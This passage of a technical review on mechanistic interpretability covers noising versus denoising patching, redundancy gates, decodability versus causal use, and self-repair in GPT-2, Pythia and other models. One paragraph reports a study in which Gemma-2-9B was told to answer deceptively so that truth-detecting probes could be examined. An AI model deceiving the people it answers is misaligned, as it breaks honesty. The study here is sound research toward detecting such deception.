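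Interactions calculated from the gains of restoring components have the opposite sign to those calculated from the damage of removing them. Restoring input A, input B or both raises an OR gate's output by 1 each time, so the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains is 1 − 2 = −1. Comparing interactions across papers therefore requires knowing whether each paper's patching removed or restored components.

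In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this contrast to classify the connections between components. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing one AND connection changed the probabilities about as much as removing two, while removing two ADDER connections changed them much more than removing one.

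When Chen and colleagues applied the method to indirect object identification, most OR gates joined connections from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. Most AND gates joined connections from heads with different functions. This suggests that a component that reads from several heads with similar functions can often use any one of them. But the three name movers also share a function, and their contributions to the final output combine like an ADDER gate. Redundancy therefore depends on how the next component combines its inputs as well as on what those inputs do.

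The labels are approximate because they depend on how many connections each method keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, additive connections missing from the denoising circuit are mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the two circuits the same number of connections. The mix of gates also depended on the search method. ACDC found about equal numbers of all three, while another method found far more ADDER connections. The counts therefore aren't a good estimate of how common OR-like redundancy is in GPT-2 small.

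### The interaction inside a single ablation

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that even patching one component involves an interaction, namely the one between that component and the rest of the model. Take a component M, a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt. Let Y(clean, corrupt) be the score when the rest of the model receives the clean prompt and M's output comes from the corrupted one. They use three quantities:

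- The natural indirect effect (NIE) is Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupt), the damage from noising M.
- The pure indirect effect (PIE) is Y(corrupt, clean) − Y(corrupt, corrupt), the gain from denoising M.
- The mediated interaction (INT) is Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupt, clean) − Y(clean, corrupt) + Y(corrupt, corrupt).

Adding the last two gives NIE = PIE + INT. The NIE therefore includes both what M does on its own and how much the rest of the model strengthens or weakens M's effect. For the earlier gates, with A as the component and B as the rest of the model, the values are:

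| Output | NIE of A | PIE of A | INT of A | Δ(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

INT has the opposite sign to Δ. A negative INT means that the component contributes less when the rest of the model works normally, as expected if another part can do the same job.

INT depends on how far M's output moves between the two prompts, how far the signal that bypasses M moves, and how curved the later computation is. Suppose the later layers add M's output to the rest of the signal and square the sum. If both values are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, INT is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. If M's clean output is only 0.5, INT is 2.25 − 0.25 − 1 + 0 = 1, or half as large. If the later layers doubled the sum instead of squaring it, INT would be 0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general bound

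|INT| ≤ (distance M moves) × (distance the rest moves) × (maximum curvature)

where the curvature is the size of the second derivative of the score, taken over the region between the four runs.

The more the two prompts differ, the more noising and denoising can disagree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all of a model's heads by NIE and by PIE, then measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differ in one word. On indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With three unrelated names in the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15, so the two rankings were almost unrelated.

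This problem can go unnoticed on artificial benchmarks. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled directly from short programs, where the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no INT for any component in 99 of 129 such models. A method could do well on those models and still rank the heads of a trained model badly.

For indirect object identification, INT helps explain why name movers and backup heads score so low under noising. Name mover 9.9 has the highest PIE of all 144 heads, 2.575, but adding its INT of −2.281 gives an NIE of 0.294, which ranks twelfth. Wang and colleagues found that four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers. Those four rank between 4th and 12th by PIE, but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

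Ranking by PIE instead would underrate induction head 5.5, which has the second-highest NIE, 1.082, but a PIE of only 0.020. Its PIE is low because the head helps detect the repeated name, and the corrupted prompts don't contain one.

A negative INT doesn't identify which components substitute for which. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed all three name movers together, the effects of three of the four backups that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) changed by no more than 0.02. The effect of backup 10.2, whose INT was only −0.07, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. INT compares a head with everything else in the model at once, so a negative value could reflect overlap with other heads or a non-linearity such as layer normalisation. Removing the name movers and then the backup tests whether that backup can replace those particular heads.

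## Why components with the same information may not be interchangeable

Recordings alone can't predict what ablations will do, even for two components that are perfect copies of each other. Ablations are therefore still needed, although they take more work.

### Four wirings with identical recordings

The toy network in the first section had a fair bit as its input and two components, A and B, that both copied it. The table compares four ways to compute an output from A and B. It shows the output when the input is 1 and the replacement value is 0. When the input is 0, these ablations change nothing. (With 1 as the replacement value, AND would be the robust wiring and OR the fragile one.)

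| Output | Intact | A set to 0 | B set to 0 | Both set to 0 | Δ(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average of A and B | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In each intact network, A, B and the output are all 0 for one input and all 1 for the other. The networks therefore have the same joint distribution and the same value for every information measure computed from it. A and B share 1 bit of information about the output. They have no unique or synergistic information under any PID measure, because someone who already knows A learns nothing from B.

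The ablations do distinguish the networks. The single-component, OR and AND wirings behave as they did in the earlier sections. When the network averages the components, removing one leaves an output of 0 or ½, so the input can still be recovered. The behaviour then survives if the next step checks whether the output exceeds ¼, but not if it checks whether the output exceeds ¾.

Recordings can't distinguish these cases because A and B always match in the intact model. The output is 0 when both are 0 and 1 when both are 1. When both are 1, setting A to 0 gives A = 0, B = 1, and setting B to 0 gives A = 1, B = 0, neither of which appears in the recordings. If the output is a single bit, it could be 0 or 1 for each of these combinations, so the recordings are consistent with four networks, one for each possible pair of ablation results: A alone, B alone, A OR B, and A AND B.

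A single neuron can make the difference. Suppose two heads add A and B to the residual stream along the same direction, so that later layers receive the sum A + B. In the intact model this sum is always 0 or 2. A neuron could then compute either of these:

A OR B = 1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B))

A AND B = ReLU((A + B) − 1)

The two formulas agree when the sum is 0 or 2 but differ when it is 1, which is the sum an ablation produces. If B's head instead wrote along a direction that the next layer ignores, the output would be A alone.

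### Near-copies and known weights

Real heads are rarely perfect copies, so recordings usually include some prompts on which they disagree. Those prompts provide some evidence about the wiring, but it can be misleading. Suppose A and B disagree only on rare names, and a third head lowers the output for rare names. The output will then be low whenever A and B disagree, even if they are wired as an OR gate. There is also less evidence for pairs that share more information, because they disagree less often.

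This limit applies to causal models in general. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that, without further assumptions, the joint distribution of a set of variables never determines the results of all interventions on them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts a related 2022 theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data underdetermine the results of interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models in which, even with infinite observational data, the missing information about interventions grows with the square of the model's size.

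Because researchers know all of a neural network's weights, they can calculate its output for A = 0, B = 1, which is exactly what an ablation run does. But this calculation uses the network's wiring, so it does not measure the information in recorded activations, and it takes the extra runs that recordings would have saved. Researchers can also inspect the weights directly, for example to see whether a later head responds to the direction in which an earlier head writes, but this gets harder when many non-linear layers lie in between.

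A weaker reply is more promising. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* notes that researchers often get around the limit by assuming that the true model belongs to a restricted class. If training mostly produced OR-like wirings, shared information would be a good, though not certain, guide to causal redundancy. Whether training does this depends on how trained networks use the information they contain, and the inference from shared information to causal redundancy can fail in several known ways.

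### Decodable information that later layers don't read

Information is decodable if someone can recover it from a component's output. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on recorded activations. A component can hold decodable information that the computation in later layers does not depend on.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) gives the minimal example of an activation vector h = (y, y), which stores the same bit twice. If an experimenter sets the first number to 0, a probe that relied on it fails, but a new probe can recover the bit from the second number. Although the vector still carries the bit, the model's accuracy collapses if the later layers read the first number, and doesn't change if they read the second.

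Jiang found a similar pattern in small models trained to track either the nesting depth of brackets or whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. When Jiang deleted the direction that a probe used, a new probe trained on what was left could always decode the variable as accurately as the original. Yet the deletion reduced the bracket models' task accuracy by nearly a third and had almost no effect on the odd-or-even task.

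A model may depend on a variable even when deleting one direction that encodes it has a tiny effect. Jiang kept deleting directions until no linear probe could predict the variable better than chance. Two pretrained models then lost 71 and 89 percent of their accuracy, compared with less than 3 percent after random deletions of the same size. Removing one copy can have no effect because the model uses a different copy, or because it can use either. Only removing several copies together shows that the model needs the information.

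Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared decoding with activation patching in a vision transformer that counts up to ten shapes in an image. The model splits the image into patches, each with its own vector, and gives its answer from an additional vector called the CLS token. In the final layers, a probe could recover the count with more than 90 percent accuracy from the vector of a patch containing a shape. But replacing that vector with one from an image with a different count no longer changed the answer, whereas replacing the CLS token did. Both vectors contain the count, but by that point only the CLS token affects the answer.

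The middle layers showed the reverse. Huang and Chang took the vector for a shape from an image with two shapes and put it in the same place in an image with only that shape. The answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count from such vectors much less reliably. A linear probe probably missed something that the later layers could use, because swapping the vectors could only change the answer if they differed between the two images.

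The count could already be read from the CLS token in the middle layers, but patching the token there had no effect. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing information from the image patches into the CLS token at that stage. If so, the later layers may overwrite or outweigh the patched value, so the result does not show that they ignore the token. A patch can have no effect because nothing downstream uses the component, or because another source supplies the same information, as in an OR gate.

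Information can be decodable from so much of a network that decodability barely narrows down where to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes on Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, were perfectly accurate at all 32 layers, while the effect of intervening was concentrated around layer 5.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, to rewrite the layer's activations as sums of learned directions called features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that the model's answer was most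 sensitive to.

Removing 16 features that were high on both lists flipped 13 percent of the answers. Removing 16 that were high only on the probe's list flipped 6 percent, and removing 16 random features flipped 1 percent. When Tiwari and colleagues selected the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2 and 8.5 percent. Some of the probe's features may also have little effect because they are rarely active. When the selection took activity into account, removing 16 features flipped 17.6 percent of the answers. So a feature's alignment with a probe is a poor predictor of whether the model uses it, but not all of the difference comes from information that later layers do not use.

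### Shared drivers and cancelling contributions

Two components often carry the same information because an earlier component drives both. In indirect object identification, for example, the S-inhibition heads drive the name movers and apparently also negative name mover 10.7, whose effect shrank when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed one S-inhibition head. Heads with a common driver tend to be active on the same prompts, but they can affect the output differently, because each head's effect depends on what it writes and how later layers use it.

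Components that carry identical information can even have opposite effects on the output, so that their contributions partly cancel. Suppose the output of the toy network is 2A − B. The intact network still outputs 0 when the input is 0 and 1 when the input is 1, so the recordings match those of the other four wirings. But when the input is 1, removing A lowers the output to −1, and removing B raises it to 2.

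Tiwari and colleagues found that the features ranked high on both of their lists partly cancelled each other out. Removing more of them flipped more answers, up to about 96 features. The lower-ranked features after that pushed the answer the other way, so removing them too undid some of the effect.

### Heads that are active together

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) tested whether groups of attention heads that are active together also matter to the model's output. It studied three models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary dense transformers, while OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only some of its feedforward blocks.

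For each of 2,000 prompts, Xu recorded the largest attention weight each head gave any token, and counted the head as focused if this weight was above the head's own median. Xu then estimated how strongly each pair of heads was linked after accounting for all the other heads, and clustered the strongly linked ones. From each clustering, Xu picked one group, partly by how well it matched known types of head, and zero-ablated the whole group. For comparison, Xu also ablated five random sets with the same number of heads.

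The table shows the change in loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token), so a positive number means the model got worse at predicting the correct token. The synthetic prompts contained a repeated pattern for the model to continue.

| Model and prompts | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change for random heads | Change in the correct token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
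| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, natural text, one routing pattern | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |
| OLMoE, natural text, all other prompts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +0.24 |

Xu counts all four tests on the dense models as passes, one of them weak. The clearest pass is OLMo on natural text, where removing the group cut accuracy from 27.8 to 10.4 percent, while removing random heads slightly improved the loss. The OLMo result on synthetic prompts is harder to interpret because the intact model got only 1 percent of them right.

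For Pythia on natural text, the correct token's logit fell by 3 but the loss barely changed. Xu interprets this as redundancy, with later layers reconstructing most of what the group contributed. A simpler possibility is that all the logits fell together, since lowering every token's logit by 3 would leave the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged without any reconstruction. Accuracy fell from 27.9 to 21.1 percent, so the group did matter, but the gap between logit and loss is not good evidence that something compensated for it.

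OLMoE was the exception. On natural text, ordinary clustering found no groups that matched known types of head. Xu then split the prompts into four sets by their routing and clustered the heads separately in each. In one set of 637 prompts, the clusters matched the known types with a score of 0.191 (chance would give 0). The best score from random splits of the same prompts averaged 0.085, and 0.191 is 3.05 standard deviations above that average. This is strong evidence that there is real structure in how the heads activate together. Yet removing a 22-head group found by that clustering lowered the loss, and lowered it more on the other prompts.

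The failure is not entirely clear-cut. The 3.05 figure describes the whole clustering, and only 2 of the 22 heads that Xu removed belonged to a known type. Removing them also lowered the correct token's logit by 1.52 on the 637 prompts, which counts as damage by Xu's own criteria. Still, the heads were active together and the model assigned more probability to the correct token without them, so joint activity is not enough to show that a group of heads helps the model.

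Even the successful tests do not show whether the heads in a group can substitute for each other. Xu removed only whole groups, not individual members. In the table of four wirings, setting both components to 0 gives the same output in every row. We would therefore expect removing a group to have a large effect whether its members are substitutes, depend on each other, or make contributions that just add up.

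The grouping method is also a weak proxy for informational redundancy, because it ignores both where the heads attend and what they write. In a side comparison on the dense models, clustering by mutual information matched the known head types about twice as well as Xu's main method, but Xu didn't ablate the resulting groups.

Xu also examined the models partway through training and found that a head's attention pattern and its usefulness can develop at different times. After about a billion tokens of training, a set of Pythia's heads already attended strongly to the previous token, but removing them improved the loss. The later layers may not yet have learned to use these heads' output. In OLMo, the heads that later specialised in attending to the first token did not yet favour it after 2 billion tokens, but removing them already hurt accuracy much more than removing random heads.

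### Choosing heads by what they seem to encode

Geneformer is a transformer trained on records of which genes are active in individual cells. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well their attention patterns matched known cases of one gene regulating another. Kendiukhov then removed heads and measured how well the model's attention predicted which genes would respond when experimenters suppressed a given gene. The intact model scored 0.704, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

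Removing the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads, which seemed to encode gene regulation, made no significant difference, with scores between 0.701 and 0.704. Removing 20 random heads did more harm, lowering the score to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. However, removing 50 random heads had no significant effect, so the drop for 20 may be due more to which heads were drawn than to a general effect of removing random heads.

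Kendiukhov attributes the lack of damage to redundancy spread across the network, but it fits the numbers at least as well that many of the top-ranked heads may come too late to influence the score. The score appears to come from the attention weights in layer 13, which also scored 0.704 in a separate test of the intact model, and removing a head can't affect earlier layers. Removing every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left the score at exactly 0.704, whereas removing the MLP in layer 8 lowered it. Disrupting the top-ranked heads did change the model's final output, by 23 times as much as disrupting random heads.

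Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, built the distinction between information and causal effect into a method for reducing false descriptions of images. They argue that a head can contain rich information and still have a negligible effect on the output, so they use two filters:

- A head is "causally redundant" if replacing its output with random noise barely changes the output of its layer.
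- A head is "information redundant" if masking the image and the text barely changes what the head itself outputs.

"Redundant" here means negligible, not that a head shares information with another head or can substitute for it. The causal filter also does not extend past the head's own layer, so a head that writes strongly in a direction that later layers do not use would pass the filter.

The causal filter may contribute little in practice. Qin and colleagues report that omitting it lowered an object-recognition score from 87.84 to 86.89. But in a separate comparison, they set the filter's threshold so low that no head could fall below it, which is equivalent to omitting the filter, and the score was 87.89. The usual threshold is three standard deviations below the average. If the heads' scores are roughly normally distributed, as Qin and colleagues found, only about 1 head in 700 falls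 that low. Both filters also assess heads one at a time, so they can't detect whether one head duplicates another's information or could take over the other's role.

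## Components that take over only after another is removed

Backup components contribute little in the intact model but much more once an experimenter removes another component. They are one source of self-repair, which is any change in later computation that partly offsets the damage from an ablation. Self-repair makes it harder to predict an ablation's effects from recordings, because a component can compensate for a loss without having held a copy of the lost information.

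### The discovery of self-repair

Wang and colleagues noticed self-repair in 2022 while tracing how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. When they removed the name mover heads, eight backup name mover heads, all in the last three layers, took over.

A year later, McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows its severed heads. Their 1,209 prompts asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). For each prompt, they ablated one whole layer at a time, using that layer's outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured two effects on the logit of the model's top answer:

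- The direct effect is the change in the logit when the layer's output is replaced but every other layer's output stays at its intact value.
- The total effect is the change when the later layers recompute.

In most layers, and for most prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of anything they build on. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit more than it had before, while the other attention layers barely changed. For ablations in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

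Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested ordinary text instead. They resample-ablated individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training data, and defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads and in several model families, but it was partial and varied widely from token to token, even for a single head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that a single clean explanation was unlikely.

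The 70 percent figure doesn't hold for other models and tasks. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models on indirect object identification. In each model, they ablated enough heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution to the margin. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered the whole loss and ended about 0.05 logits above its original margin. The largest, with 12 billion, recovered only about 0.12 of the 0.5 logits.

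### Later heads that copy more of the answer

Ablating a name mover removes what it wrote at the end of the sentence, but the name is still in the residual stream at the position of "Mary", where a later head can read it.

Gong and colleagues found that, in the intact model, backup head 10.6 places 0.29 of its attention on the correct name but adds only 0.07 to the logit margin. After they removed the three name movers, the head added 0.21. On average, the eight backups place 0.19 of their attention on the correct name in the intact model, compared with 0.03 for other heads.

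After the removal, the backups' output vectors were only 15 percent longer on average, but their combined direct contribution to the margin roughly tripled. The extra length is too small to explain the increase, so the content of their output must also have changed. A shift in their attention from other words to the correct name would explain this change, but the attention figures are for the intact model only, so the shift is an inference.

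Another experiment supports the idea that the backups respond to the state of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the version of the stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups started copying names. Some change between that version and the one the backups normally read usually prevents this copying.

The backups may not respond directly to the name movers' output. Gupta and colleagues studied retrieval heads, a broader group that includes heads like the name movers. When they removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected backups, the backups barely changed. The backups did contribute more when the retrieval heads were fully ablated, so they seem to respond mainly to changes in the components between the retrieval heads and themselves.

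The backup heads probably had a partial copy of the answer before the ablation, since they were already attending to the correct name. But much of what they supply afterward seems to be newly copied from the earlier position. Recording their outputs in the intact model could show some information about the name without showing how much they would contribute after the ablation.

### Suppression and erasure that weaken

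A component can also offset an ablation by doing less. The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, normally attend to the correct name and lower its logit. *Copy Suppression* (2023) tested whether these heads depend on the name movers by replacing the name movers' signal in their input with one from sentences containing three unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary", the correct name, and "John", with a difference in attention of 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10. Without a stronger focus on "Mary", they no longer lower her logit relative to John's.

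MLP layers do something similar, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. Rushing and Nanda illustrate it with an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Ablating the early component removes x but also stops the later one from subtracting 0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. By their definition, the remaining 0.7x is self-repair.

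The model has lost the entire 0.3x that the pair contributed, so nothing has replaced the early component. There appears to be "repair" only when this loss is compared with the direct effect, which ignores the later subtraction. The pair's interaction effect is positive (+0.7x) only because the later component does less harm once the early one is gone, as with head 10.7 earlier. Self-repair therefore includes cases without causal redundancy.

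Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to a small number of neurons. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron, out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer, made up for 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. The neurons that compensate vary with the text. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16 percent of tokens.

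Weaker erasure also accounts for part of the Hydra effect. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, most of the compensation came from attention, but by layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLP layers that were erasing less.

A head that suppresses "Mary" can be informationally redundant with a name mover in the intact model, even though the two have opposite effects on the output. But removing the name movers also removes much of the head's information. The repair it can provide is also limited, because once its suppression has fallen to zero, it can help further only if its effect changes sign.

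### Rescaling by layer normalisation

Layer normalisation can offset an ablation without any component holding a spare copy. Its divisor is proportional to the length of the residual stream vector. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the vector shorter. The divisor then shrinks, which scales up everything that remains.

If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, Rushing and Nanda's formula for a last-layer head is

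change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation scales up the residual stream by 2 percent. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the rescaling offsets more than half of the 0.5 drop that removing the head would otherwise cause.

Pythia-1B isolates this effect because its attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so only normalisation and the unembedding come after the last layer's heads. Ablating some of those heads still did less damage than expected from their direct effects.

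Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but they warn that the figure is rough. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, examined compensation in models that judge whether statements are true and attributed at most 4.5 percent of it to normalisation.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of one token, while Ahmad and colleagues measured the margin between two answers, which is usually smaller and so gains less from rescaling. If the margin in the example above were 3.5, a 2 percent increase would add 0.07. Ahmad and colleagues also replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, which doesn't necessarily shorten the stream.

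### Redistribution by softmax

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so lowering one weight raises the others. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, show how this can hide the importance of a position. Take a head that reads three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and suppose the values at those positions are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. (Real values are vectors, but the arithmetic is the same.)

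The softmax function computes these weights from raw attention scores. If an experimenter removes the first position's score, its weight moves to the second position and the output is still 1. Removing only the second position's score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both scores moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

In this case, a spare copy existed beforehand, because two positions held the same value and the head was already reading both. The redundancy is between two positions that one head reads, not between two heads. It matters when an ablation earlier in the network changes a head's attention scores. If the experimenter replaces the head's whole output, softmax's redistribution of attention has no effect.

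Edin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the two largest attention scores together often had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. They looked only at cases where several positions contributed substantially, so their result doesn't establish how common the mechanism is overall.

### How much each mechanism contributes

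Gupta and colleagues measured how much of the repair came from different sources. They call the direct contribution of the ablated heads the deficit, and write the final damage to the margin as

damage = deficit − weaker suppression − response of other components − normalisation

After ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the model recovered 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The other components are all the remaining heads and MLP layers, so the 0.51 includes the effects of MLP erasure as well as backup heads.

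Gong and colleagues took similar measurements in GPT-2 small. The table shows direct contributions to the logit margin before and after they removed the three name movers. The row for the rest of the model is the difference between the heads' total and the margin.

| Source | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
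| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Rest of the model | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Logit margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers contributed nearly the whole margin in favor of the correct name, yet removing them lowered it by only 11 percent. The backups accounted for about half of the recovery, and the rest came from heads outside the backup group, whose combined contribution to the margin changed from negative to positive. Weaker suppression is probably part of this change, because the negative name mover 10.7 was repeatedly among the eight heads whose direct contributions rose most.

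The earlier joint ablation did 1.9 times as much damage as the single-head ablations combined, which showed that the backups matter more once the name movers are gone. It didn't show how much of the repair comes from changes in the backups, because removing a head also removes whatever it was contributing before the name movers were removed.

### Freezing heads to test whether they carry the repair

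An experimenter can remove the name movers while holding another head's output at its value in the intact model, which isolates the effect of that head's response to the removal. If the margin falls further than it did when the head's output could change, the head's response was making up for part of the loss.

Three hypothetical heads show why this test is better than a second ablation. The middle columns give each head's contribution to the margin, and the last two show how much further the margin falls if nothing else changes.

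| Head | Intact | After the first ablation | Further fall if ablated | Further fall if frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady contributor | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Backup | +0.1 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Suppressor | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

Ablation makes the steady contributor look like part of the repair, although it did not respond to the removal. It also misses the suppressor's role in the repair, because removing the remaining suppression raises the margin. Freezing classifies all three components correctly.

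When Gong and colleagues froze the eight backups in GPT-2 small, the margin fell by a further 0.57 logits, about a quarter of the 2.2 logits the model had recovered. This drop is only about half of the backups' 1.11 gain in direct contribution. Some of that gain may come from normalisation, which the freeze leaves in place, and other heads may partly make up for the freeze.

Backup head 9.0 is in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and before 10.0, so removing those three heads can't change its input or what it writes. Freezing its output therefore has no effect, and any growth in its direct contribution must come from rescaling.

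The freezing result is weaker evidence for this group of heads than it may seem. Freezing eight random heads lowered the margin by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so freezing some random groups probably lowered it as much as freezing the backups did. Another group, which Gong and colleagues chose with a gradient-based method, contained none of the eight backups, and freezing it lowered the margin by 1.36. The backups contribute to the repair, but so do heads that nobody had labelled as backups.

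Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test on the Pythia models, after ablations that removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They froze the backups they had identified, then froze the copy-suppression heads as well.

| Model | Deficit | Damage with no freeze | Backups frozen | Backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

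In the small model, most of the repair disappeared only when the suppressors were frozen too. The backups mattered more in the large model, where freezing them caused a loss of 0.30 logits, even though the net change in direct contributions from all the remaining heads outside the suppressor group was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that responses in different heads may partly cancel out, so some heads may be compensating even when the net response is small.

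### A gradual response

Backup components seem to take over gradually, although the word "backup" suggests that they switch on when another component fails. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter and measured the extra damage from ablating a backup at each step. The damage rose almost in a straight line, from 0.047 with the name movers at full strength to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 with them gone.

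Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works this way. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's judgement about whether a statement was true. They then varied the strength λ of the signal in those neurons. At λ = 1 the neurons had their normal values, at λ = −1 they had their values for a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and λ = 0 was halfway between. The contribution E of a later component was close to a straight line:

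E(λ) = own + γλ

Here, "own" is the component's contribution when the signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the signal. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

Of the 81 later components tested, 52 were counterweights, 16 had a positive γ, and 13 showed no reliable response. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance in the contributions at ½ and −½, depending on the model. A component that switched on at a threshold would not follow such a line. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on indirect object identification also followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

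Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation releases an opposition that was already active. This explanation fits suppressors well, but a component can have a negative γ without opposing anything in the intact model. Head 10.6 went from +0.07 to +0.21 when the name movers were removed. If that removal corresponds to λ = 0, the head's "own" value is 0.21 and its γ is −0.14, so it would count as a counterweight even though it already supported the correct name in the intact model. The evidence therefore shows that the sensitivity exists before the ablation, but it doesn't show that every backup was opposing the answer. Ahmad and colleagues also selected the 81 components for having weights that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights among them may not be typical.

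A gradual response also makes it harder to decide which components to credit for a behaviour. Edin and colleagues argue that only those active before the ablation should be credited. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would have been fatal, both are responsible. But even if Archduke Franz Ferdinand would have died of cancer had he survived the shooting in Sarajevo, we would not call cancer a cause of his actual death. Head 10.6 falls between these cases, because it was already contributing a little before the ablation.

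### Why self-repair exists

Nobody removes a model's heads in normal use, so it isn't obvious why training would produce self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, though it may strengthen the effect in other models.

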